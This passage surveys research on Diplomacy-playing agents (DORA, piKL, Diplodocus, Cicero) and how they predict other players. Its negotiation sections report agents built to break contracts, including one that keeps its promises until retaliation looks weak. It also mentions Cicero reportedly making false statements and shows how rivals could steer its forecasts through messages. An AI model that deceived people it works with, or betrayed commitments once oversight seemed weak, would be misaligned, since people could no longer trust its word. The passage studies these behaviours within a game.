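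On the other reading, DORA learned no model of other players separate from its own way of playing. The same policy network proposes actions for every country, so its forecast for England is what DORA would do as England. Its apparent predictions about a partner may only reflect a convention that all the copies share.

In the two-plan game, scores are not enough to determine whether an agent predicts its partner's choice. One agent might choose A because it expects its partner to choose A, while another might choose A without any expectation about its partner. Both score 1 with copies of themselves and 0.1 with people. Their behavior differs only if someone changes the prediction. If the first agent is told that its partner chooses B nine times in ten, it switches to B and earns 0.9, but the second agent cannot use that information.

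DORA's search can use a prediction of how a particular opponent will play. Bakhtin and colleagues made one small change to the procedure to train the agent that beat DORA at France against Austria. The search took DORA's actual policy as given and improved only the other side's play, instead of computing an equilibrium for both sides, so the agent learned a best response to DORA. In ordinary self-play, the prediction always comes from DORA's own equilibrium. Even with a better prediction of people's moves on the current turn, the value function would still assume that copies of DORA play all the later turns. The human-anchored training of 2022 addressed both problems.

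Bakhtin and colleagues report no test of whether DORA's networks represent anything about other players' aims. Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) ran such a test in a much simpler task in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* Three agents learned together to cover three landmarks, one each. The researchers then trained a linear classifier to predict, from one agent's internal activity, which landmark another agent would end up covering. It was right 50 to 70 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing, and it did better than a classifier that used only the agent's raw observations. So the network had made information about its partners' destinations easier to extract.

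But agents from this kind of training still failed with unfamiliar partners. In the version without special measures, each agent had developed a favourite landmark, and one went to the third landmark in 99 per cent of successful episodes. When Matiisen and colleagues paired it with two agents that always went to fixed landmarks and left only the second one free, the group covered all three in 2 per cent of episodes. A network can therefore hold some information about its partners' goals and still depend on a convention that new partners do not follow, and this could also be true of DORA.

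### What the experiment leaves open

DORA faced only copies of itself, so it had nothing to gain from telling different kinds of partner apart. Its failure with outsiders may come from that lack of variety rather than from the absence of human data. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this. Its agents played 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Half of an agent's games were against another learner and half were against simple opponents with randomly chosen habits, and nobody told the agent which it was facing.

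These agents learned to infer an opponent's habits from earlier rounds and adapt during the game, and they came to cooperate with one another. When they trained only against another learner, they ended up defecting against each other. The same happened when the researchers identified the opponent at the start, so that the agents had nothing to infer. The game is much simpler than Diplomacy, with only two players and two actions, but the results show that agents can learn to make inferences about a particular partner without human examples if the partners differ enough.

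Even with varied partners, DORA could not have learned to recognise individual players' habits well, because its input covers only the current board, the previous one and the latest orders. If an ally has chosen plan B five turns in a row, the input includes at most the last of those choices. A version with a longer memory and a mixed set of opponents might have learned to recognise people's habits as it met them. The 2021 experiment cannot rule this out, nor can it show that DORA reached a true equilibrium in the seven-player game, where regret matching and the value updates lack the guarantees they have with two players.

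DORA also never exchanged messages, so its training never required it to judge whether a promise was sincere or let it make a false one. Self-play with free-form messages would probably make the problem of conventions worse, since the copies would have to settle on what words mean as well as on plans. The Cicero paper cites earlier experiments in which agents did well at tasks that needed communication but used language people could not interpret.

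## Predicting people as habit plus self-interest, 2022

DORA had not learned from self-play how people play. Imitation networks predicted people better but played weakly, while equilibrium search, such as SearchBot's, played well but predicted people poorly. In December 2021, Jacob and colleagues introduced piKL, a planning method that combines imitation with search. It assumes that people usually follow habit, but are more likely to depart from it the more they stand to gain.

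### The formula

The habit comes from an anchor policy, written τ, which is a policy that a network has learned by imitating human games. The self-interest is the player's expected score. piKL assumes that a player picks the policy π that makes this quantity as large as possible:

expected score of π − λ · KL(π, τ)

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

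KL(π, τ) = Σ π(a) log [π(a) / τ(a)]

The sum runs over the player's possible actions a. The divergence is zero when π and τ are the same, and it grows as π gives more probability to actions that are unlikely under τ. The anchor strength λ sets how much the divergence counts against the player.

If the other players' play is held fixed, exactly one policy maximises the quantity:

π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a) / λ)

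Q(a) is the expected score of action a against the others' play, and exp is the exponential function. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The program computes the right-hand side for every action and divides each result by their sum, so that the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose Italy can attack Austria or hold. People in similar positions attack one time in five, so the anchor probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8. Attacking is worth 0.20 to Italy and holding 0.15. At λ = 0.1, the attack has a weight of 0.2 × exp(2), about 1.48, and holding has a weight of 0.8 × exp(1.5), about 3.59. The predicted chance of an attack is 1.48 out of 5.06, or about 0.29. At λ = 0.3 it is about 0.23, close to the anchor's 0.2, and at λ = 0.01 it is about 0.97.

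The penalty keeps the prediction at λ = 0.1 close to habit. Always attacking would score 0.20, but a penalty of 0.16 would reduce that to 0.04. Following habit exactly would score 0.16 with no penalty, and the formula's compromise scores about 0.162 after its penalty. If people choose one action a tenth as often as another, it must be worth about 2.3λ more for the formula to give both the same probability. That difference is 0.23 at λ = 0.1, nearly a quarter of all the points in the game, and 0.0023 at λ = 0.001.

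In the Turkish opening that SearchBot misjudged, the search raised the probability of the move to Armenia from 25 to 83 per cent for an estimated gain of one percentage point. With the same estimates, and counting only Armenia and the more usual move to Constantinople, the formula at λ = 0.1 raises Armenia's share only from 29 to 31 per cent.

Economists had used a similar rule in the quantal response equilibrium, a model that McKelvey and Palfrey published in 1995. In that model, people make mistakes, but mistakes become exponentially rarer as the loss in payoff grows. Jacob and colleagues point out that piKL tends towards this equilibrium if the anchor policy makes all actions equally likely. piKL also accounts for which actions people favour to begin with.

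### Seven forecasts that depend on one another

In a real game nobody's play is fixed, because Italy's best choice depends on Austria's and Austria's depends on Italy's. piKL therefore runs in rounds, as SearchBot's regret matching does. The imitation network first proposes up to 30 likely actions for each player. In every round each player draws an action from their current policy, and the program scores all of that player's listed actions against the six actions the others drew. Q(a) is the average of those scores so far. The new policy comes from a slightly longer version of the formula:

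π(a) ∝ exp { [Q(a) + λ log τ(a)] / (κ + λ) }

The extra number κ keeps the early rounds cautious, when Q is based on few draws. It shrinks as the rounds go on, and once it is negligible, the formula reduces to the short one. After 512 rounds, the program averages each player's policies over all the rounds and draws its orders from its own average policy.

In the earlier example, a German army can either attack Prussia with promised English support or stay and guard Berlin. Here England has a habit of keeping such promises 80 per cent of the time, with λ = 0.1, and Germany plays its best response. If Germany attacks, England gets 0.16 for supporting and 0.20 for taking Berlin. The formula predicts that England supports with probability 0.73. Attacking is Germany's better move whenever that probability is above 0.5, so Germany does attack and the two forecasts agree. Germany expects about 0.167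 and England 0.171, compared with 0.14 and 0.147 in the equilibrium without habits. England gives up a little on this turn by following its habit, but both players do better because Germany can count on it. If England's λ were 0.01, it would keep the promise only 7 per cent of the time against a German player who always attacked, and Germany would do better to guard Berlin.

Jacob and colleagues prove that, with any number of players, the distance between the averaged policy and the anchor policy has an upper bound that shrinks as λ grows. They prove convergence to an equilibrium of the penalised game only for two-player zero-sum games.

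### Tests against pure imitation

To test whether adding self-interest improves the forecasts, the researchers compared piKL with its anchor policy, the imitation network, on 226 no-press games that neither had trained on. They counted how often each method's most probable order for a unit matched the one the person wrote. At λ = 0.1, piKL was about as accurate as the imitation network for both weak and strong players, and it was as good at estimating the probabilities of the other orders. One piKL player at this setting scored 21.1 per cent against six copies of the imitation network, where an equally strong player would score 14.3 per cent.

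Weaker anchoring made piKL somewhat less accurate at predicting people but stronger at the game. At λ = 0.001 it scored 52.7 per cent against the same opponents, compared with 46.5 per cent for the same search with no anchor, probably because it could better predict what the six imitators would do. It also predicted people about 6 per cent better than the unanchored search. Programs that had learned by self-play were much worse at prediction. DORA got 29.1 per cent of orders right, and the human-started agent of 2021, whose training games drew candidate actions from a human policy, got 37.8 per cent.

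In Diplomacy, self-interest made the forecaster a better player but not clearly a better forecaster. In chess and Go, it improved both play and prediction. The usual search method for those games already pulls towards a starting policy in a similar way, and Jacob and colleagues used networks that imitate people as that policy. In chess, the share of moves predicted correctly for players rated around 1900 rose from 53.2 to 54.3 per cent. The gain was larger for stronger players and in slower games, as one would expect if those players were planning ahead and the search captured some of that planning.

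The difference may arise because a value in Diplomacy depends on guesses about six other people, which makes it a noisier guide to what a player wants. Another possible reason is that the anchor policy already reflects a good deal of self-interest. People attack more often when it benefits them, and a network that imitates them learns to predict this from the position, so the exp(Q/λ) term counts some of that self-interest twice.

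### Not knowing which kind of player one faces

A model with a single λ treats all players as equally habitual. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* replaces the single value with a probability distribution over several values of λ, in a version called DiL-piKL ("distributional lambda"). In each round of the calculation, every player draws a λ at random from the distribution and follows the formula with that value. Each λ can be read as a type of player, with a high λ for someone who plays by habit and a low λ for someone who calculates their own interest. The distribution expresses uncertainty about which type an opponent is.

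In its games the program gave equal weight to λ values of 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001. For the Italian player above, these four types attack with probabilities of about 0.29, 0.97, 1 and 1, so the forecast is about 0.82. A single λ of 0.01 would give Italy a 3 per cent chance of holding, while the mixture gives it 18 per cent, nearly all from the most habitual type (λ = 0.1). The mixture can therefore predict mostly sensible play and still allow for an odd move.

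When the program calculates the forecasts, it draws its own type, λ, from the same distribution, but it then chooses its orders with λ = 0.0001, which is close to a plain best response. The stated reason is that the other players do not know its true type, so they will react to it as they would to a typical player, and it can exploit that. On the first turn it uses higher values for both steps, choosing its orders with λ = 0.01, so that its openings vary and look more like people's.

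This very simple model of what others believe about the program is the same for every opponent and doesn't change during the game. If the Italian player holds on a turn when attacking was clearly better, an observer choosing between λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.01 should become about 96 per cent sure that the player is the habitual type. DiL-piKL doesn't make this update, and on the next turn it treats all four types as equally likely again.

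### Diplodocus

The first version of piKL learned both its habits and its values from human games. Jacob and colleagues trained the value network on positions from those games, after a network that imitated people had played each one forward for four to eight phases. This is a weakness, because a position's value depends on how well the players will play from there, and imitation networks blunder.

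Most of the same researchers then put DiL-piKL inside self-play and called the resulting agent Diplodocus. Training closely follows DORA's, but uses DiL-piKL instead of regret matching on every turn. The networks are first trained to imitate play from about 46,000 games on webdiplomacy.net, and the anchor policy stays fixed throughout training. In the training games, agents choose actions using random values of λ, so the networks learn about positions that arise from both habitual and calculating play. The designers found that, with this variety, they no longer needed DORA's method of searching for unlisted actions.

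DORA's rule for updating values stays the same but gives different results. In the German and English example, an England that usually keeps its promises would move Germany's estimate towards 0.167 instead of 0.14. The value function therefore learns what positions are worth among strong players who still play recognisably like humans, including what an alliance is worth when people tend to honour it. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* names a forerunner, the method of Lerer and Peysakhovich, which combined self-play with imitation of samples of human play.

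An agent that started from the same networks trained on human games, but then trained with regret matching and no fixed anchor, drifted from human play as training went on. It ended far behind Diplodocus both in its score against human-like programs and in how well it predicted people's moves. The learned values mattered as much as the search. DiL-piKL played hardly better than a search without an anchor when it used networks trained only on human games, but much better when it used networks from the new self-play.

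Diplodocus had two versions. Diplodocus-Low trained with types 0.0001 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-High with 0.01 and 0.1. The names refer to the smaller λ in each pair. High's was larger, so the players in its training games kept closer to human habits.

### The tournament

Sixty-two people, from beginners to experts, took part in the tournament in which DORA did poorly. It had 200 no-press games, each with one anonymous program, and each of the four programs played 50 games. The organisers recruited players through Diplomacy mailing lists and webdiplomacy.net, and paid them by the hour so that nobody gained by colluding. Turns lasted up to five minutes, and from the game year 1909 each game had a known chance of ending every year. Anonymity mattered because, according to the *Supplementary Materials*, some players in the same group's earlier no-press experiments had tried to identify the program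 so they could attack it.

Besides the two versions of Diplodocus and DORA, the field included BRBot, the agent that had trained alongside imitators of people. This is a new program, not the BRBot that Gray and colleagues built in 2020. It is the most useful comparison because it models other people by habit alone. The table also gives scores from a separate test among programs. The ranks cover the 43 people and programs that played at least five games, and come from a rating that adjusts for the strength of the opposition and the countries each player was assigned.

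| Agent | Forecast of others in training | Score among programs (%) | Score among people (%) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | habit plus self-interest | 28 ± 1 | 27 ± 4 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | habit plus self-interest | 29 ± 1 | 26 ± 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | habit alone | 18 ± 1 | 23 ± 4 | 6 |
| DORA | its own equilibrium | 13 ± 1 | 13 ± 3 | 32 |

A person who averaged 25 per cent over 13 games came second. Two people had higher averages than either Diplodocus agent, but one had played only two games and the other only one. The contractor who ran the games also ended many of the first 80 or so earlier than the rules allowed.

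The margins of error, which are one standard error, are wide. The Diplodocus paper cautions that the results do not prove that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or clearly better than BRBot. Diplodocus-High's four-point lead over BRBot is less than one standard error of the difference, whereas its 14-point lead over DORA is nearly three. The tournament is therefore good evidence that a program needs some model of human habit to do well among people, but weak evidence that adding self-interest to that model helps.

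Diplodocus scored about ten points higher than BRBot in the test among programs, but five of the eight programs in the pool used DiL-piKL. Diplodocus was therefore playing mostly against opponents that behaved as its model predicted. The designers' explanation for the gap is still plausible. They argue that people avoid the worst blunders more often than an imitation network does, so a program that trains against pure imitators learns to wait for mistakes that people seldom make.

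The three experts who criticised DORA's play each reviewed seven games by every program. Two chose Diplodocus-Low as both the strongest program and the one they would most like to work with, and the third chose Diplodocus-High on both counts. They disagreed sharply about the details, and one thought Diplodocus-Low "exceptional" while another thought it "very weak". Some of their complaints fit the way the program models people. One said that Diplodocus-High kept proposing the same alliance to a player who had already declined it. Another said that Diplodocus-Low seemed to reconsider its alliances every turn, and so lost the goodwill it had earned. Like DORA, neither version keeps any record of an opponent beyond the last two board positions and the latest orders.

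### What kind of model of a person this is

piKL's forecast has parts from all three sources. Its designers wrote the formula, and with it the assumption that everyone wants a higher expected score and pays a price for acting unusually. The habits come from records of human games. In Diplodocus, the values come from play.

This makes it possible to say roughly how much each part contributed to a prediction. When the formula gives Italy a 0.29 chance of attacking, 0.20 comes from what people usually do and 0.09 from the extra score. If the attack becomes more valuable, the prediction rises by a calculable amount. A pure imitation network may respond the same way, but only if it has learned the pattern from its training games. In this sense piKL represents what England wants, and can apply it to positions without close precedents. No one has separately tested whether piKL forecasts better than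 imitation in such positions, where its advantage ought to be largest.

But the model treats every player as wanting the same thing. If a player would rather ruin a traitor than finish second, the model can represent this only as a habit, and only as far as the imitation network can recognise revenge from the board and the latest orders. The penalty also doesn't distinguish between reasons for an unusual or unprofitable choice. One Italian player may hold because he overlooked the attack, and another because she values Austria's friendship. The formula gives both the same probability of attacking next turn, although a single message to each would probably reveal the difference. Diplodocus has no messages to read, whereas Cicero, according to its paper, starts planning from a forecast that takes the conversation into account.

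## Negotiating in fixed codes, 1988 to 2022

Programs much older than Diplodocus could exchange messages with other players. Computers could not follow ordinary conversation in the 1980s, so designers gave their programs a formal language with a small vocabulary and an exact meaning for every sentence. A program could interpret an offer in such a language exactly, but it still had to estimate whether the sender would carry it out.

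### Diplomat

Sarit Kraus and Daniel Lehmann built a program called Diplomat at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Kraus and Lehmann (1988), in *DIPLOMAT, An Agent in a Multi Agent Environment*, contrast it with chess and checkers programs because it has to choose intermediate goals and explain them to possible allies or hide them. They organised it like the government of a country at war, with a prime minister, a ministry of defence, a foreign office, a military headquarters and an intelligence service. The foreign office negotiated, the headquarters wrote the orders and the intelligence service studied the other players. *Designing and Building a Negotiating Automated Agent* (1995), a longer account, describes each module as a changing set of smaller "local agents".

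Diplomat's language had four kinds of message: declarations, questions, suggestions and answers. *Evaluation of Suggestions during Automated Negotiations* (Kraus, Ephrati and Lehmann, 1989) explains how the program handled suggestions. If England proposed cooperating against Germany, Diplomat applied a quick rule of thumb and kept talking as long as there was some hope of benefit. If Turkey proposed attacking Serbia with Russian support while a Russian army moved to Galicia, Diplomat looked for sets of orders that fitted the proposal, estimated what both sides would gain or lose from each set, and compared them with its other plans. It could then accept, refuse, ignore the message, ask for details or send back a better suggestion. It evaluated more than 70 per cent of suggestions and asked for more detail about the rest.

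Diplomat's designers had it estimate each player's loyalty and willingness to take risks from what the player did and wrote. It used the loyalty estimate to judge whether that player would keep an agreement. It also treated an agreed detail as still in force until the other side said otherwise or acted against it, because Kraus and colleagues had found that human negotiators do the same. The designers gave Diplomat personality settings of its own, including loyalty and aggressiveness, which could change during a game and partly determined whether it kept its word.

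Kraus and colleagues examined 63 agreements between Diplomat and another power. In 92 per cent of them, or about 58, Diplomat correctly predicted whether its ally intended to keep the agreement. They don't report how many agreements the allies actually kept, which makes the figure hard to judge. If the allies kept 58, a program that always predicted they would keep their agreements would have done just as well.

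The 1989 paper also reports that Diplomat played better than experienced people over 100 seasons, and that many of its opponents did not guess which player was the program. It gives no scores, and 100 seasons is 50 game years, enough for only a handful of full games.

### DAIDE and the programs that followed

In 2002 Rose, Norman and Williams published the Diplomacy Artificial Intelligence Development Environment, or DAIDE, which gave programs by different authors a common way to play and communicate. Its vocabulary consists of three-letter codes. PRP (PCE (ENG FRA)) proposes peace between England and France, and the answer may be YES, REJ for a refusal or BWX, which means roughly "none of your business". DAIDE divides the language into levels. The lowest covers peace, alliances against named powers and draws, the next adds proposals for particular orders, and higher ones add features such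 as conditions and explanations. Each program's developer decides how much of the language it supports and how far it should trust the messages it receives.

Van Hal's Albert (2010) can negotiate at the lower levels and assesses its rivals by rules that he wrote. Its known results against DipNet and SearchBot come from no-press games, so they measure how well those rules handle units but not how well they assess promises.

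Ferreira, Cardoso and Reis wrote DipBlue (2015) for a similar platform. It builds on DumbBot, a simple program by Norman that values each territory according to who controls it and which units are nearby. DipBlue adjusts these values with a trust score for each rival, which falls when the rival acts against it and rises while they are at peace. A low score makes that rival a more attractive target. Ferreira and colleagues reported that negotiating helped DipBlue when all its allies were trustworthy and helped far less when some were not, as one would expect from a score that reflects only past conduct. If England stays loyal for five years in order to take Berlin in the sixth, England's score is highest just before the attack.

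D-Brane (de Jonge and Sierra, 2017) searches for joint plans for the current turn that would give both partners more supply centres. The only motive it attributes to other players is gaining centres that turn, and it keeps no record of their character. De Jonge and Sierra reported that it outplayed earlier programs even when it did not negotiate. In 2017 and 2018, a yearly competition for negotiating programs used Diplomacy. Entrants supplied the negotiation, and D-Brane wrote the orders. None of the entries played significantly better than a program that did not negotiate.

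### Agreeing on a contract

Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, let much stronger players exchange messages. The team, mostly at DeepMind, started from agents that Anthony and colleagues had trained for no-press play, first on human games and then through sampled best responses. They kept those networks fixed and added a separate procedure for making contracts about the next turn. A contract lists the actions each of two players may take.

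In the simpler of two versions, the only contract available is peace. A player breaks it by trying to enter a province that the partner occupies, by entering or holding one of the partner's supply centres, or by helping another unit to do either. An agent decides whether to propose peace by comparing two estimates of its chance of winning. For the first, it draws likely orders for all seven players from their policies, works out the resulting positions and averages the value function's estimates. For the second, it redraws only the two partners' orders that would break the peace, and averages again. If the second estimate is higher, it proposes the contract, which takes effect if the other player has proposed it too.

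The other version uses contracts that specify every order both partners will write. Each agent may offer one contract to each rival, then chooses a single contract from all those it has made or received. Two agents have a deal if they choose the same one. A greedy offer is therefore likely to fail, since the recipient may have a better one from someone else.

Agents rank these contracts by a rule from bargaining theory, the Nash bargaining solution. For each contract the program multiplies the two partners' gains over what they would expect without a deal, and prefers the largest product:

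score of a contract = (d₁ − n₁) × (d₂ − n₂)

Here d₁ and d₂ are the partners' chances of winning under the contract, and n₁ and n₂ are their chances without it. If the contract would lower either partner's chance, the score is zero. In the earlier example, a German army can attack Prussia with English support. Suppose that without a deal Germany would guard Berlin and England would move on it, giving them chances of 0.14 and 0.12. A contract for the supported attack raises these to 0.20 and 0.16, so it scores 0.06 × 0.04, or 0.0024. Another contract that gave Germany 0.23 and England 0.13 would add just as much in total but score only 0.0009, because England would gain so little.

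Germany might also have a good offer from France. To account for this, the program simulates the other negotiations and raises the no-deal figure of any player who could do better elsewhere. If France's offer is worth 0.17 to Germany, the English contract's score falls to 0.0012. The program therefore estimates what a deal is worth to its partner as well as to itself when choosing what to offer, whereas DipBlue's trust score includes no such estimate.

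The contracts were binding in the first experiments. Kramár and colleagues played 10,000 games with each number of negotiating agents from one to six, filling the other seats with silent copies of the same player. The negotiators won up to 2.49 times as often as the silent agents when contracts specified every order, and up to 56 per cent more often with peace contracts. Their advantage grew with the number of negotiators. The gain must come from the contracts, since both kinds of agent used the same networks and chose orders by the same method.

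### Breaking it

The next experiments removed the guarantee that contracts would be kept. Kramár and colleagues call the agents described so far Baseline Negotiators. These agents still kept their contracts and still assumed that their partners would. The assumption enters through the partner's policy:

new probability of a = π(a) / (sum of π over permitted actions), if the contract permits a; otherwise 0

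If Germany's forecast gives England a 0.6 probability of supporting the attack and 0.4 of taking Berlin, those probabilities become 1 and 0 once the two sign a contract. The forecast should change only a little, because players make such promises whether or not they are sincere. A Baseline Negotiator also doesn't learn from broken contracts, so it signs the next one with the same confidence.

A Conditional Deviator negotiates exactly as a Baseline Negotiator does but chooses its orders differently. It draws candidate actions from its full policy, including ones that the contract forbids, and estimates the value of each, assuming that its partner will comply. It does the same for actions that the contract permits, and breaks the contract if the best action from the full policy scores higher than the best permitted one. In the example, an English Conditional Deviator forecasts with certainty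 that Germany will attack Prussia. It values supporting the attack at 0.16 and taking Berlin at 0.20, so it orders its fleet to Berlin.

Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often as Baseline Negotiators. Part of their advantage is that they predict their partner's orders exactly, as BRBot did against imitation networks in 2020. They can do so because the partner has announced its orders in the contract and will submit them. A cruder agent, the Simple Deviator, signs contracts and then chooses its orders as if it had signed nothing, without even using the partner's promise to predict the partner's move. It still did clearly better than the Baseline Negotiators, whose orders leave them vulnerable to moves the contract forbids.

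These agents break promises because Kramár and colleagues wrote a step that lets them. The frozen networks supply the values that make a particular breach look profitable, but a Baseline Negotiator with the same networks never breaks a contract because it considers only permitted actions. The deviators calculate their offers the same way an honest agent does, without estimating what the partner believes or selecting offers that mislead. They need only an accurate forecast that the partner will comply. The source of their broken promises is therefore far easier to trace than that of false statements in free language, such as those Cicero reportedly made.

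### Making it costly

Kramár and colleagues then gave the honest agents two ways to respond. Binary Negotiators make no further deals with a player who has broken a contract with them. Sanctioning Agents go further and try to make that player lose. From then until the end of the game they choose the action a that maximises

own value of a − α × deviator's value of a

with α set to 1, so that hurting the deviator counts as much as helping themselves. Suppose England has taken Berlin and Germany can choose between an action worth 0.15 to itself and 0.20 to England, and another worth 0.14 and 0.16. The usual rule picks the first. The Sanctioning Agent compares −0.05 with −0.02 and picks the second, paying 0.01 to cost England 0.04.

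Refusing to deal with Conditional Deviators sharply cut their advantage and in some line-ups reversed it, though they could still come out ahead when few of the other players were Binary Negotiators. Punishment worked better. When Sanctioning Agents outnumbered deviators, the deviators won much less often than the Sanctioning Agents. The Conditional Deviator looks only one turn ahead, so it breaks a contract for the slightest estimated gain, usually early, and then faces hostile neighbours for the rest of the game. Its value function does not account for this because it was trained on games without contracts or punishment.

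A more patient deviator takes this into account. The Learned Deviator behaves honestly until two conditions hold in the same turn. The immediate gain from breaking a contract must exceed one threshold, and a measure of the others' power to retaliate must be below another. That measure is low if none of its contract partners is strong. It is also low if one partner is so dominant among its rivals that it would probably attack anyway. Once both conditions hold, the agent becomes a Conditional Deviator. The researchers tried many pairs of thresholds, each in more than 40,000 games with one Learned Deviator and six Sanctioning Agents. The best pairs gave these results:

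| | Peace contracts | Contracts for every order |
|---|---|---|
| How much more often it won than a Sanctioning Agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Average turn on which it first broke a contract | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of the games in which it did | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Share of those games that it won | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| Share of all its contracts that it kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |

The advantage is tiny. If every game has a winner, 1.7 per cent more wins means that the deviator wins about 14.5 per cent of games and each of the others 14.25, a gap not much larger than the sampling error in 40,000 games. The agent waits to break its agreements until it is likely to win and its victims are weak, so the 53 per cent is not a win rate for treachery in general. Kramár and colleagues note that people sometimes do the same, keeping their promises until one decisive breach late in the game. They suggest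 that the rules of Diplomacy reward this pattern, so both people and programs can arrive at it.

The prospect of retaliation changed the agent's conduct. Two numbers determine its honesty, and the researchers tuned them against six opponents who always punish breaches. Against six Baseline Negotiators, the same search would presumably have settled on much earlier breaches. The Sanctioning Agents also punish because of a rule written for them, not because they learned to. Punishing puts the punisher at a disadvantage, which grows as more players break contracts. When Kramár and colleagues examined what would happen if agents could change these habits, they found that a population of Sanctioning Agents is only close to an equilibrium, because some members could gain by breaking contracts or by letting other players' breaches go unpunished.

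## How Cicero predicts what other players will do

Kramár and colleagues' agents signed contracts with exact meanings, but people who play full-press Diplomacy write in ordinary English, often vaguely. In 2022 Bakhtin and colleagues at Meta built Cicero, which they described as the first program to play this form of the game at a human level, and entered it anonymously in 40 online games. One part of Cicero writes messages. Another, the planner, predicts every player's orders for the current turn and chooses Cicero's own. The planner runs again each time Cicero sends or receives a message, and when time is up Cicero plays the latest plan.

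### Forecasts from the board and the conversation

Cicero's planning starts with a language model that predicts players' orders. The designers took a network trained on ordinary text, trained it to predict the messages in human Diplomacy games, and then trained it to predict the players' orders. The training data came from webdiplomacy.net, where 40,408 games had messages, almost 13 million in all. The model receives a text description of the position, recent orders, draw votes, the game's rules and the player's rating, along with the messages that player has exchanged with the other six. It predicts orders for the current turn and the next few steps of the game.

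In training, the model had to predict the orders of all seven countries from what one player could see. If Cicero is England, it can read its own conversations with France and Russia but not the messages France and Russia send each other. A model trained on everyone's messages would have learned to rely on evidence that Cicero never has in a game.

Cicero's anchor policy for each player changes with the conversation. Unlike Diplodocus, Cicero also has as much of the text of earlier exchanges as fits within the model's limit of 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words). If Germany complained two turns ago about a broken promise, the complaint can affect the forecast of Germany's orders.

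Used alone, this model is easy to manipulate. Bakhtin and colleagues tested its forecast for England in one position early in a game. It gave a 94 per cent probability to a convoy to Norway, the natural continuation. They then added a message from Russia thanking England for agreeing to convoy the army to Belgium instead, which Russia would much prefer. England had not agreed to this, but the model now gave an 85 per cent probability to a convoy to Belgium. They explain that people seldom send such thanks unless there has been an agreement. The model had learned that thanks and compliance go together, but not that the agreement causes both. A program that simply followed the model's forecast of its own orders would therefore let rivals influence those orders through their messages. Meta AI's announcement of the program, *CICERO* (2022), describes the same manipulation with a unit in Paris.

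### Thirty-five actions for each player

The planner can compare only a small number of actions, so it first makes a list of candidates for each player. It samples 30 actions from the anchor policy, which is slow to run, and up to 1,024 from a much faster policy that Cicero learned in self-play and that ignores messages. It keeps the 30 actions from the faster policy's sample to which that policy gives the highest probabilities. The anchor policy then gives each of those a probability that takes the conversation into account. From the combined 60 actions, the planner keeps the 35 with the highest probabilities under the anchor policy.

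The fast policy is meant to supply good moves that people rarely think of, but Cicero uses the anchor policy to choose the final list of moves. In a complicated position, where people have dozens of ordinary options, an excellent but unusual move may well be left out. This would affect Cicero's own choices as much as its forecasts of other players' moves.

### A separate calculation for each partner

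Cicero then applies piKL, which predicts each player's moves as a compromise between the anchor policy and the player's self-interest. Diplodocus ran one piKL calculation for all seven players together, which is reasonable when there are no messages because everyone has the same information. In full-press play, a joint calculation would let players react to conversations they never saw. For example, if Cicero, playing Italy, privately told Austria that it would move to Venice, the calculation would let France adjust its orders in response.

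Cicero runs piKL six times, once with each rival. To predict England's orders, for example, it computes an anchor policy for England and another for itself from their conversation, the board and recent orders. In each of 256 rounds, both players draw actions, and the self-play policy fills in orders for the other five players that fit those actions. Cicero works out the resulting position, and the value function estimates how good it is for each of them. At the end, Cicero keeps only the forecast of England.

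The calculation also produces a forecast of the moves England expects from Cicero, and Meta AI describes the planner as predicting what other players think Cicero will do. In the forecast for Austria, Cicero is likely to move to Venice, while in the forecast for France it is not. Cicero therefore estimates separately what each rival believes about it, whereas Diplodocus used one estimate for all of them. The estimate for England still assumes that England weighs habit and gain by the same formula as Cicero and assigns the same value to each position.

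As in Diplodocus, each player in the calculation draws an anchor strength (λ) at random in every round. Cicero uses six equally likely values from 0.001 to 0.3, each about three times the one before. Bakhtin and colleagues chose a wide range so that Cicero's plans would work whether or not people did what their messages implied.

Cicero also adjusts its λ values to the situation. It plays out 100 quick continuations to the next movement turn and measures how much a player's expected score varies among them. If the variation is twice what is usual at the start of a game, every λ roughly doubles, which keeps the forecast closer to habit. The developers chose this because they had informally observed that people seem less sensitive to a given gain when a lot is uncertain. On the first turn, every λ is ten times larger so that Cicero predicts and plays the range of openings that people use.

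### Putting the six forecasts together

Forecasting each of the six rivals separately misses the agreements they make with one another. Suppose Cicero, as Austria, has an army in Munich. France may attack it or move to the Ruhr instead, and Germany will support one move or the other. After talking with France, Cicero puts the probability of an attack on Munich at 0.8. Germany has revealed nothing, so it is equally likely to support either move. If the two choices were independent, the probability of a supported attack on Munich would be 0.4. But France and Germany have probably talked, and if so their orders will match, which makes a supported attack more likely than that.

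Cicero estimates how well they will match from the self-play policy, which predicts the orders of several countries jointly. It draws 1,000 combinations of the six rivals' actions from the separate forecasts and gives each combination a weight:

weight = joint probability / product of the separate probabilities

Both parts of this ratio come from the self-play policy. If that policy gives 0.45 to each of the two matching combinations and 0.05 to each mismatch, each single choice has a probability of 0.5. A matching combination then has a weight of 0.45 / (0.5 × 0.5), or 1.8, and a mismatch has a weight of 0.2. The weight of 1.8 raises the probability of the supported attack on Munich from 0.4 to 0.72.

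The probability that Germany supports the move to Munich has also risen from 0.5 to 0.74, entirely because of what France wrote. Cicero's conversation with one player can thus change its forecast for another. But the weights come from a policy that doesn't take messages as input, so if France and Germany have been quarrelling for three years and the board doesn't show it, Cicero will still predict that they coordinate about as well as any two players in their position.

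### Choosing Cicero's own orders

With a joint forecast of the six rivals, Cicero picks the action a on its own list that maximises

u(a) + λ log τ(a)

Here u(a) is the expected score of the action against the forecast, and τ(a) is its probability under the anchor policy, which takes Cicero's conversations into account. λ is 0.003, so an action ten times as likely as another under the anchor policy gets an advantage of 0.003 × log 10, or about 0.007, which is less than one percentage point of the game's score. For a rival whose λ is 0.1, the same tenfold difference gives an advantage of 0.23.

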